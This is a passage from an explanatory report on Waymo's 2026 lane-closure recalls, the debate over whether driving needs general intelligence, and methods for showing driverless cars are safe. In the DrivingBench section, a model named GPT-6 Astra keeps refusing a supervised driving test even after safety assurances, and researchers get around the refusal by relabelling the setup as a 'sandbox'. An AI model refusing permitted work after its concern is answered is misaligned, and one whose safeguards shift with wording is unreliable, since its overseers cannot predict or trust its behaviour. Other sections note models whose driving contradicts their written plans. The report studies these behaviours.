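In each of these recall reports, Waymo estimated that 100% of the cars covered had the defect. The cars run the same software, so if one fails to handle an arrangement of cones, the next one probably will too. The dates are consistent with this. Of the 24 entries that Waymo listed in 2026, 15 happened on three days: April 19, May 18 and November 9.

Mistakes that cars share matter to road crews because they can send many cars into the same closure. Suppose ten cars pass each of 1,000 closures, and one pass in a hundred ends with a car in the closed lane. If the mistakes are independent, as they roughly are for human drivers, the 100 entries are spread over about 96 closures, and few crews see more than one car. If the mistakes come entirely from shared software, all ten cars enter the closed lane at 10 of the closures, and none do at the other 990. The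 average is the same in both cases, so an average crash rate does not show the difference. A real fleet is somewhere between these extremes, because traffic and light vary from one pass to the next.

Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo updated all of its freeway cars in 13 days in June, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. But a new fault can spread the same way. The release that caused the school bus violations reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first known violation followed on September 22. Companies can limit this danger by sending a release to a few cars first, but those cars may drive for weeks without encountering a situation that the new version handles badly.

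California banned all Waymos from the freeways for the same reason. When a human driver enters a closed lane, the police can deal with that driver, but California had no reason to think that the Waymos that had not yet entered one would behave differently.

### How much comfort is a record without collisions?

Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It said the same of all 11 entries in the November recall. The company also called its two new recalls standard steps in its safety process.

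A car that misreads a lane closure may still detect a worker standing in the lane and brake. Waymo made a similar argument when it wrote that the sensors for detecting people kept working while its cars drove past school buses.

But eleven entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that none of the eleven did. That calculation treats the entries as independent, but cars that enter the same closure on the same night face much the same conditions, which makes the evidence weaker still.

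Even with good sensors, a car needs enough distance to stop. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8.3 metres per second squared, the rate used earlier for the Santa Monica collision, needs about 65 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 23 metres from 35 mph. If a worker steps out from behind a truck 40 metres ahead, only the slower car stops in time. The June update included slowing down in possible construction zones, which was probably its most useful protection for road crews. Yet according to Tiền Phong, the November recall report warns that a car may continue at high speed after it enters a closed lane.

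## Does driving require general intelligence?

In most of the failures just described, the car detected what was ahead but did not act on what that meant. Some researchers expect such failures to continue until cars understand the world about as broadly as people do. Others reply that cars without that understanding have already driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

A narrow AI system has "specialized skills and capabilities limited to specific tasks or domains", according to a quiz from *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025). A chess program is an example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most of the mental work that people can, including tasks its makers never planned for. In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, kraemahz (2022) asked whether only an AGI could drive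 wherever a person can, which is SAE's Level 5. "AGI-complete" means that anything able to solve the problem would have to be an AGI.

### Rare situations and other people

Nearly all driving is routine. To build *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving records for unusual and difficult situations, such as a flock of birds or furniture in the road. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter such situations for about three miles.

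These situations make up the long tail, in which each kind of event is rare but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles (both figures are invented). A car would then encounter one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 200 million miles, the fleet would still not have encountered about 1,350 of the kinds (10,000 × e⁻²). It would encounter a new kind about every 74,000 miles, or 27 times a week if it drove two million miles a week. Another 200 million miles would expose the fleet to most of the remaining kinds, but a real long tail also contains even rarer events. The software therefore has to cope with things it has never encountered, and supporters of the claim think this takes a broad understanding of the world.

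Other people also make driving difficult. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which the sensors show much the same stretch of free road. In one, a highway lane is jammed and the car can drive past it. In the other, a school has just let out and a school bus is waiting across the road, so children may cross between the parked vehicles. The safe speed is lower in the second scene, though it would not be during a school holiday. Ullrich and colleagues think human drivers are still better at combining such clues. These kinds of clues were also at issue in the Santa Monica collision.

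kraemahz adds people who set out to interfere with the car. They might box it in, throw paint at its cameras or pose as road workers to rob it. One reader replied with a custom from Karachi, where drivers waiting at a quiet junction pull away if a motorcycle stops beside them, because the rider may be a mugger. Nobody could learn that from the traffic code. Another reader doubted that people handle such attacks well either. That is a fair objection, since a human driver is also stuck when someone stands in front of the car.

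Latapie (2025) argues in *Common Sense Is All You Need* that cars cannot reach Level 5 without common sense, and that reliance on remote staff shows that today's cars lack it. But he also says that all animals have common sense. If they do, the common sense his argument calls for is well short of human-level intelligence. He offers no measurements showing that progress will plateau before Level 5.

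### A teenager's practice and a robotaxi's

A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours. The dataset for *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from the chip company Nvidia, contains 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, including test data. That is 1,600 times the 50 hours a learner might practise. Some people conclude that machine learning lacks something that lets humans learn from very few examples.

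The usual reply is that the teenager already knew a lot about the world before she started driving. Someone who has been awake for 14 hours a day for 16 years has had about 82,000 hours of experience, which happens to be close to Nvidia's total. Hardly any of that was driving practice, but she learned from it how balls roll, how dogs behave and what an impatient person is likely to do.

This reply weakens the case for a missing ingredient, but it supports the idea that broad experience helps a driver. The teenager learns to drive quickly because she already knows a lot about the world.

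Slow learning is also less of a problem for a company than for a learner driver, because the company can train its software once and copy it to thousands of cars. Slow learning matters most in rare situations, where there may be only one or two examples to learn from.

### Brooks's argument about dates

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks used driving to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a long way off. He reasoned that a human-level AGI ought to be able to drive, so AGI could not arrive before cars could drive themselves. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long and probably much longer.

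He wrote that cars do not need general intelligence, though he was less sure about Level 5. When a reader took him to mean that the lack of AGI was holding back self-driving cars, he replied that he had not said so.

Brooks's short-term forecasts were mostly accurate. Elon Musk had spoken of a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks predicted that none would operate without a safety driver by the end of that year, and Tesla's service did not open until 2025. He also expected driverless cars to work only where cities had modified the roads for them, but Waymo's cars drive on ordinary streets.

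Brooks's figure of 30 to 50 years had weaker support. A reader quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of phasing in. That forecast is about how fast the cars will spread and gives little indication of when the technology will first work. Brooks answered that Urmson meant Level 5. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, so Brooks has not yet been proved wrong on that point.

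The argument also has a logical gap, because AGI could come from other research first. If that AGI could drive, it would make self-driving cars possible, so AGI could arrive sooner than car engineers could solve driving on their own.

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes Brooks again comparing the hubris about self-driving cars when he first made his predictions to the hubris in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards AGI.

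### How much do the restrictions explain?

The best evidence that driving does not require general intelligence is that driverless taxis exist. Waymo opened its public service in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini, so that service cannot have depended on Gemini's general knowledge. Driving may also be easier than it looks because, as a reader replying to kraemahz pointed out, a car only has to make the kinds of decisions that people make in a few seconds.

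There are exceptions. When the highway patrol holds back traffic, a driver may have to wait for several minutes and remember why. But the car can also usually slow down or stop when it detects a situation it cannot interpret, an advantage that many other jobs do not offer.

Whether this record refutes the claim depends on how much of it is due to the restrictions that companies place on their cars.

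Sensors and maps probably matter least to whether a car can drive at all. Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers without lidar, and Wayve has adapted its supervised system to new cities without detailed maps. Lidar and detailed maps may still make driving safer. But maps are least useful in the situations at issue here, because a map made last month does not show tonight's lane closure.

Remote help takes little staff time, at most about two minutes per Waymo ride, but the San Francisco power cut showed that the service can stop working properly when there isn't enough of that help. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need it. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for whether self-driving cars succeed in the next ten years. That rate would also be a good measure of how much of the understanding still comes from people.

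The most important factor is the operating domain, which is the set of roads and conditions a car is allowed to drive in. When Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and closed lanes, the company responded in part by keeping them off the roads where this happened. A taxi driver who kept entering closed lanes would have to learn not to, but a robotaxi company can stop driving on freeways and continue to operate. Its mileage is therefore evidence of how its cars handle the situations that remain after the company has excluded some of the hardest.

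Even so, the restrictions do not fully explain the cars' success. Waymo has expanded from part of the Phoenix area to 15 cities, including San Francisco, where the streets contain cable cars, double-parked trucks and people behaving oddly at all hours. Its cars handle this variety without general intelligence, so Level 4 driving in large cities does not require it, though Level 5 driving might.

### General knowledge inside a driving system

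Many developers now take a middle position, putting a model with general knowledge inside a system that only drives. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls models that combine images, language and driving commands particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes because they have broad world knowledge. Waymo says its vision-language model can help interpret the gestures of a police officer directing traffic at a crash, for example. But Waymo's cars still mishandled hand signals and cones in 2026, so the model has not been enough to prevent these errors.

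Safety engineers have been more cautious. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) considered only machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context, leaving out end-to-end learning and AGI because these raise questions that need much more research and public debate. They were concerned with how to show that a car is safe, and did not argue that a narrow system would drive better.

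In the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024), Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues dispute that narrow AI is the only viable solution. They argue that general AI could handle unusual cases better at higher levels of automation, and that end-to-end learning, especially in modular form, has shown potential for better performance. They base this judgement on recent progress in AI and report no driving tests of their own. Burton and McDermid had limited their topic without claiming that nothing else could work, so the two positions differ less than they appear to.

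Ullrich and colleagues also reject cars that keep learning individually on the road, because every car in a fleet should behave the same way. They prefer regular updates trained offline. Although they support general AI, they would leave out learning on the spot, which people usually count as part of general intelligence.

### Tests in rare situations

Xu and colleagues built a test from 1,505 of their clips. It scores a model out of 10 for staying close to paths that human raters liked. The best entry, a language model that reasons in words before it chooses a path, scored 7.99. Two other entries of that type scored 7.56 and 7.74, and two without a language model scored 7.72 and 7.78, so general knowledge gave no consistent advantage. The best entry was also trained with the test score as a reward, and that score has the loopholes described earlier.

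The researchers also trained a version of Gemini on 2,037 clips, about 11 hours of driving, which is less practice than a teenage learner gets. It did nearly as well as some specialised entries. But a lightweight network with no language model scored slightly higher, so it is hard to attribute the result to Gemini's general knowledge.

Evidence from Germany is more favourable to general models. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 scenarios collected over two years, including accidents, roadworks and bad weather. None of the models had trained on these scenarios. A path scores up to 10 if it resembles an expert's, up to 7 if its speed is wrong, up to 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction (for example, to turn right), and 0 if it crashes.

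| Type of model | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Driving models that do not reason in words | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Driving models that do | 3.1 to 5.1 |
| Models built for robots | 2.2 to 4.4 |
| General-purpose models, without driving-specific training | 3.6 to 4.2 |
| The expert's own actions, in simplified form | 5.9 |

All three general-purpose models (from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) beat the three driving models that do not reason in words, though one did so only narrowly. Nvidia's newer Alpamayo models, which combine reasoning with driving data, scored highest. This is the best support so far for the middle position.

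However, the written reasoning does not seem to be what helps. Wagner and colleagues found that between 50% and 97% of the paths, depending on the model, departed from what the model had just written. In one case, the model wrote that part of its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer left, but it then held its speed and went straight. For eight of the ten models, carrying out the written plan with a simple motion model gave better results than the model's own path. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, the best planners in the test.

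Removing the reasoning from the four driving models that use it changed their scores by less than 0.2 points. Training on explanations of rare scenes from *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset from UCLA and the driving company Motional, improved a model's planning even when the model wrote no explanation while driving. Broad knowledge may therefore help mostly through what the network learns in training.

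In both of the tests that score single paths, other road users do not react to the car. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 open models with questions about road scenes and then had them drive in 100 simulated scenarios. A model's ability to answer questions about a scene is evidently a poor predictor of its ability to drive through it. Qwen3-VL 8B and MiniCPM-V did about equally well on the questions, with 45.1 and 45.5 points out of 100, but in the simulator MiniCPM-V scored 5.4, six times as high as Qwen3-VL's 0.9.

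Simulated scores can also overstate how well a model drives. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) warns that when a simulator rewards progress and penalises collisions, a model that always slows down can come close to the best possible score without using the camera. It proposes removing or mirroring the images to see whether the driving changes.

### Four general models drive a Toyota

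*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general models in a real car, a Toyota Corolla. Each model had to follow a 127-metre course marked with cones in a car park. The models received camera images and set the steering and speed, up to 3.5 metres per second (about 8 mph). While a model worked out its next command, the car kept moving until the previous command expired. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes.

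| Model | Share of course completed, by attempt | Typical time to issue a driving command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s |

GPT-6 Astra's second attempt shows that a general model, probably with little or no training on driving, can steer a real car round a simple course. But it took almost five minutes, and a person would need less than one. Astra typically needed 4.9 seconds to respond, and a car at 25 mph covers about 55 metres in that time, so it is far too slow for traffic.

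Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, mostly because the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the side based on the cones' colours. Before its third attempt, it wrote that it would ignore the colours, but it then drove straight ahead and failed in the same place. Wagner and colleagues found a similar gap between what models write and what they do.

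Each model had only one conversation, so the ranking could change if the test were repeated. The Corolla's wide turning circle also made errors hard to correct. The results still bear on Brooks's claim that driving is "a very low bound" on AGI. These models do well on many difficult digital tasks, yet two of the four never got past the first turn. AI is evidently not acquiring human abilities in order of how easy people find them.

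### Knowledge, goals and actions

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "general" can refer to how much a system knows, how many goals it can pursue or how many kinds of action it can take. People are general in all three ways, so it is easy to assume that a driver must be too.

Driving seems to need broad knowledge. Almost anything can fall off a truck or walk into the road, and the failures with cones, school buses and hand signals involved rules and customs that people learn largely outside a car. The knowledge can often be shallow, since driving requires knowing that a mattress in the road is safer to hit than a fridge, but not how either is made. Nobody knows how much knowledge would be enough for Level 5.

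A self-driving car's goals can stay narrow: it has to reach its destination safely and legally without getting in other people's way. Ranking these goals is difficult, but inventing new ones would not make the car drive better. Burton and McDermid advise against using systems that can adapt their own goals for safety-related tasks in open environments, because nobody could be sure that the new goals would be appropriate.

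A general model can also apply rules from its other work to driving. While Ramabadran and colleagues were developing their test, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive once it identified the car as real. Assurances about the safety driver only made it refuse earlier. It drove consistently after the researchers cut most references to the real car and added "sandbox" to the control software's name. A robotaxi would be unreliable if its driving depended on such wording.

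The range of actions is even narrower, consisting of little more than steering, braking, accelerating and signalling. When something goes wrong, human drivers can also get out to look under the car, move a fallen cone or ask a police officer what to do. Robotaxi companies leave most of this to remote staff and roadside crews. Without them, a car would need more knowledge and more ways to act, which better driving software alone would not provide.

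## How is a driverless system shown to be safe before release?

A recall corrects cars that are already on the road, but a company also has to predict how safely its cars will drive before it takes the employee out of the driver's seat, and again before each major software release. Test driving can't measure the rate of fatal crashes in advance, because they are so rare that no company can drive far enough.

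### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a system is involved in R deaths per mile on average. If the deaths are independent, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−Rn). A long enough run without a death is evidence that the rate is below R, because a system with that rate or a worse one would probably not have managed it. To reach confidence C, the run has to be so long that this chance falls to 1 − C. Solving e^(−Rn) = 1 − C for n gives

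miles = −ln(1 − C) / R

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate. The distance is about 3.0 divided by the US rate. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

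The current figure is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. But the second half of the year is usually deadlier, so the full-year rate is a better basis.

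Robotaxi fleets are now much larger than a hundred cars, but before release each car needs a person ready to take over. Driving 272 million miles at 25 mph would therefore take nearly 11 million hours of supervision.

Many good systems would also fail the test. A system as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing the distance without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Even one ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. After a single death, the company would need 431 million miles in total to reach the same confidence.

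Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more ambitious claims and for less serious events:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

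Developers can learn a lot about ordinary crashes from test driving. But a low rate of scrapes in city traffic does not guarantee a low rate of deaths, because the same car might enter a closed freeway lane at high speed once in a million miles.

Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that test miles are comparable to human miles only if the cars drive in the same range of conditions, and with the same frequency, as human drivers. The national death rate includes deaths on rural highways and motorcycles, which a test fleet on city streets may rarely encounter.

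### Why updates weaken the evidence

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. If a fleet drove two million miles a week and got new software every eight weeks (both figures are invented), each version would cover 16 million miles, or about 6% of the 272 million.

Ullrich and colleagues argue that adapting a trained network to a new task changes the numbers inside it and therefore its behaviour, making any earlier validation obsolete. That goes too far for a whole car, since the brakes, the sensors and most of the driving stay the same. But engineers can't tell from the changed numbers which behaviour has changed. Waymo, for example, could not have learned from the miles driven before August 2025 that its new release would lead to school bus violations.

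In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), a paper on how Waymo approves releases, Favarò, Schnelle and other Waymo staff report that the company still uses data from earlier versions where its engineers consider them relevant. It also compares each release with earlier ones to check whether anything has got worse. This is sensible, but changes with unexpected side effects are the most likely to make old data misleading without anyone noticing.

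### What the standards cover

Since test miles cannot settle the matter, companies combine several kinds of evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, the definition recognises that no activity is free of risk. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles both use it, and both take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). (Whether the definition is good enough is a separate dispute.)

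Several standards describe what a company should do to reach that goal. Applying each to the same closed lane shows that they cover different causes of harm.

| Standard | What it covers | Example at a lane closure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | A camera loses power as the car approaches the cones |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough | The cameras work, but the software doesn't treat the cones as a barrier |
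| UL 4600 | What a safety case must address | Nobody is responsible for keeping the list of planned closures up to date |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, from design to operation | The training data contain few closures at night |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the four. Engineers using it rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could control it. The third rating is hard to apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) also point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that the standard was designed for software that behaves predictably within limits set in advance. A neural network can misread a scene even when no component is faulty.

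ISO 21448 deals with that kind of error. It sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Suppose a car passes every daylight test of closures marked with cones but misreads some closures in heavy rain. The daylight closures are known and safe, and the rainy ones are known and unsafe, so engineers can fix the software or keep the car out of heavy rain. The hardest group is unknown and unsafe, such as an arrangement of patrol cars that nobody has thought to test. The standard requires a search for such situations, for example by randomly varying simulated scenes.

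Statisticians use the Good–Turing method to estimate roughly what share of future dangerous events will be of a kind not yet recorded. If a company has recorded 500 dangerous events and 20 of them are each the only one of their kind, then about 4% of future events (20 in 500) will be of a new kind. The estimate works only while the roads and the software stay much the same.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the company to write a safety case and lists the topics the case must cover, including maintenance and the people who work with the cars. It does not set a maximum crash rate or require any specific test. Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, led the drafting.

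ISO/PAS 8800 sets safety objectives for AI in road vehicles but leaves open how to meet them. Hodge and colleagues see this as a gap, because a company knows it must test how its model handles rare cases but gets little guidance on how to produce those cases or how much testing is enough. ISO/TS 5083, another recent document, covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) cites ISO/TS 5083 among the sources on quantifying the remaining risk.

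### One branch of a safety case

*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case for driverless operation as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company decided that its system is safe enough. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller supporting claims branching out below, and evidence such as a test report at the end of each branch. Notes beside the claims record the conditions under which they hold.

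The claim "the vehicle does not enter closed lanes" would be disproved by a single entry. A more useful claim is that the fleet enters closed freeway lanes so rarely, and responds so well when it does, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The branch below is an invented example based on the failures of 2026.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car avoids planned closures | Comparison of the company's closure list with what crews actually closed | Road agencies publish closures correctly and on time | Crews often close lanes that are not on the list |
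| The software recognises other closures | Tests with different cones, signs, vehicles, light and weather | The tests resemble the closures that cars will encounter | A car treats a closed lane as open on the road |
| The planner stays out of a lane it knows is closed | Tests that combine a closure with another hazard, such as a truck braking ahead | The tests include the combinations that matter | A log shows that the software classified the lane as closed but entered without an emergency |
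| A car that enters anyway slows down and avoids workers | Track tests with dummies, and records of how fast remote staff respond | The sensors detect workers within the stopping distance | A car continues through the closure at high speed |

The assumptions deserve as much attention as the evidence. A thousand successful tests with cones do not support the second sub-claim if many crews close lanes with patrol cars instead. The last column also matters because the company uses it to commit in advance to what would change its mind. When Waymo's cars passed between cones in May 2026, either the second or the third sub-claim would have failed, and engineers would have had to find out which before repairing the argument. The cars' further entries in October would have shown that the repair was inadequate.

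Suppose a fleet would come across 1,000 closed lanes a week but uses the closure list to avoid 900 of them. If the software misreads 1 in 100 of the rest, about one car a week enters a closed lane. Reducing that to one a year would require an error rate of 1 in 5,200, and the safety evidence would need to be strong enough to show a rate that low.

The formula for test miles also works for closures. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 100, the company needs about 300 tests without a failure, and for 1 in 5,200 it needs about 15,600. That is far more manageable than driving hundreds of millions of miles, because every test involves a closure. But the tests must be a fair sample of real closures, since 15,600 tests on similar rows of cones would show very little about how the system handles other kinds.

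### From hazards to test scenarios

Engineers begin by working out what could go wrong. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides hazards into three groups: those in the vehicle's equipment and computers, in how it drives, and in how the service is run. The closed-lane entries mostly belong to the second group. The backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut belongs to the third, and testing a single car would not have revealed it.

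In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers examine each command in the system for ways it could cause harm. A command may be missing, be wrong for the situation, come at the wrong time, or stop too soon. For the command "stay stopped", an engineer considering the last possibility would ask what happens when a police officer disappears behind crossing traffic, as one did before the May 2026 collision. STPA's weakness is that it can generate a very large number of scenarios, and Hodge and colleagues note that only a few are the rare cases that most need testing.

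Engineers turn a hazard into a test by making it more specific in steps. They might start with a description in words, such as "a crew has closed the right lane at night". Next they give each feature a range, for example cones between 5 and 25 metres apart. Finally they choose exact values and run the test. Eight features with ten possible values each produce 100 million combinations. At ten seconds per test, running them all would take about 32 years of simulated driving for one kind of closure.

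Companies and researchers therefore have to choose which scenarios to test. Hodge and colleagues have one language model write scenarios and a second criticise them. A simulator then runs the revised versions. Depending on the results, the next batch covers either more situations like those that caused failures or parts of the range that the tests have not reached. The whole process runs on a laptop. This is a good way to find faults, but it cannot show how often they occur on the road, because it deliberately searches for them.

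For that, engineers need records of ordinary driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) explains how to combine these records with test results. For each scenario, engineers multiply how often it occurs by the chance of a crash and the harm a crash would do, then add up the results for the whole operating domain. Suppose a driver ahead brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, and the car crashes in one of every million such cases. Suppose also that the car meets a lane closure once every 10,000 miles and crashes in one of every 10,000 such cases. Lane closures would then cause ten times as many crashes per mile as hard braking, even though they occur a tenth as often.

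The sum covers only the scenarios on the list. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that link separate scenario databases so that a company can search all of them and measure how well the results cover its operating domain. Linking the databases should help with scenarios that are rare in one country and common in another, but it won't reveal situations that nobody has recorded.

A company also has to decide what counts as passing. Some requirements in the UN regulation are specific, such as a minimum following distance, and a test can check them directly. Others are general, such as not causing any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. European rules use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, but nobody has defined that benchmark in numbers for most situations. Op den Camp and de Gelder mention one attempt, in which expert assessors judged how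 well people drove, but so far it covers only following distance on highways.

### Simulation, tracks and supervised driving

A failure in simulation is useful even if the simulator is crude, because engineers can check on a test track whether it also happens there. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which a simple simulator was enough to find bugs in a robot's navigation. A pass is weaker evidence, because it applies to real driving only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road.

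Op den Camp and de Gelder say that test results are useful in a safety case only if the company has also validated its tools, including its models of sensors, vehicles and people. One way to validate them is to stage the same lane closure on a track and in the simulator. The software might recognise the closed lane from 120 metres in the simulator but only 80 metres on the track. At 65 mph the car needs about 65 metres to stop, so its real margin is 15 metres, while the simulator indicated 55.

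A simulator that matches a few staged closures may still be inaccurate for rare ones. Ullrich and colleagues recommend a gradual return to real roads, during which engineers correct both the simulator and the driving software as differences appear.

Closed courses let engineers repeat dangerous situations safely, for example by pulling a dummy worker out from behind a truck. But testing on them is slow and covers only the situations engineers think to set up. If nobody thinks of a road closed off by patrol cars instead of cones, neither the track nor the simulator will include it.

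Supervised driving on public roads can expose a car to situations that nobody planned. By 2020, Waymo had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). But when the operator takes over, engineers can't observe what the car would have done. They have to simulate the next few seconds to estimate whether it would have crashed, so even evidence from real roads can depend on the simulator.

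In a staged release, the company removes the human operator but limits the harm a mistake can do. Favarò and colleagues describe four controls that Waymo uses: the conditions the release may drive in, how quickly it spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how those miles are divided between cities. Suppose a new version has a fault that causes a serious crash once every million miles on average. If the first stage ends after 100,000 miles in total, the expected number of such crashes is 0.1. The chance that the fault causes no crash in that stage, and so stays hidden, is about 90% (e⁻⁰·¹). The mileage limit therefore reduces harm but is unlikely to reveal a fault this rare.

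Monitoring continues after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this monitoring as a check on whether the cars perform as well as Waymo expected when it approved them.

### Who approves a Waymo release

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the company reviews its cars' readiness before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The review has twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues set out:

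| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards in the equipment, the driving and the service, with risk targets |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Results of the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model such as NIEON, the simulated attentive human |
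| Predicted collisions | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Traffic rules | Test scores and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
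| Conservative severity | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low", and deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, with the option of suspending service |

The owner of each method runs it and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board decides whether to approve the release, and with what limits. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

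The release decision is a judgement on all twelve criteria together, and none automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that so many different risks cannot yet be combined into a single number. A single event can still block a release or lead to restrictions on cars already on the road, and both have happened.

Waymo has published more about its approval process than most companies, but Favarò and colleagues give no targets. They say industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Without targets, outsiders can check that Waymo considers traffic violations, but not how many it accepts.

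If Waymo followed its stated policy, it reviewed both the August 2025 release that led to the school bus violations and the June 2026 update that was meant to keep cars out of closed lanes. In that case, the 2026 failures mean that either its predictions were wrong or its targets allowed for such events. The published material does not show which, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo needs better tests or stricter targets.

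### Cars that follow instructions in ordinary language

A passenger in today's robotaxi chooses a destination and can ask the car to pull over. Some experimental systems also follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "overtake that van". This creates a new hazard, because an instruction can be dangerous even when the software works perfectly.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose RAISE, a method for writing safety cases for cars that use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and text into driving commands. They extend ordinary hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, to also cover safe instructions and what should happen when the car follows them.

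The safety case then has two reusable parts, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, since a car that refused every instruction would pass the first part. Refusing a safe instruction can also be dangerous, for example if a passenger has noticed a child behind the car and tells it to stop reversing.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a research system that drives using a camera. They considered nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. "Move into the empty lane" is reasonable on an open freeway, but not when the lane is empty because a road crew has closed it. The car must therefore recognise the closure before it can judge the instruction, and this is the ability that failed in 2026.

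The work is a template for an argument and provides little evidence that such cars are safe. Its top claim covers only the CARLA simulator, and Yu and colleagues leave the handling of ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions to future work. A company using the template would still need to measure how often its car accepts instructions it should refuse.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

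Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has long criticised safety cases. She says that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend towards confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and overlooking or explaining away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, because they are then more likely to find its hazards.

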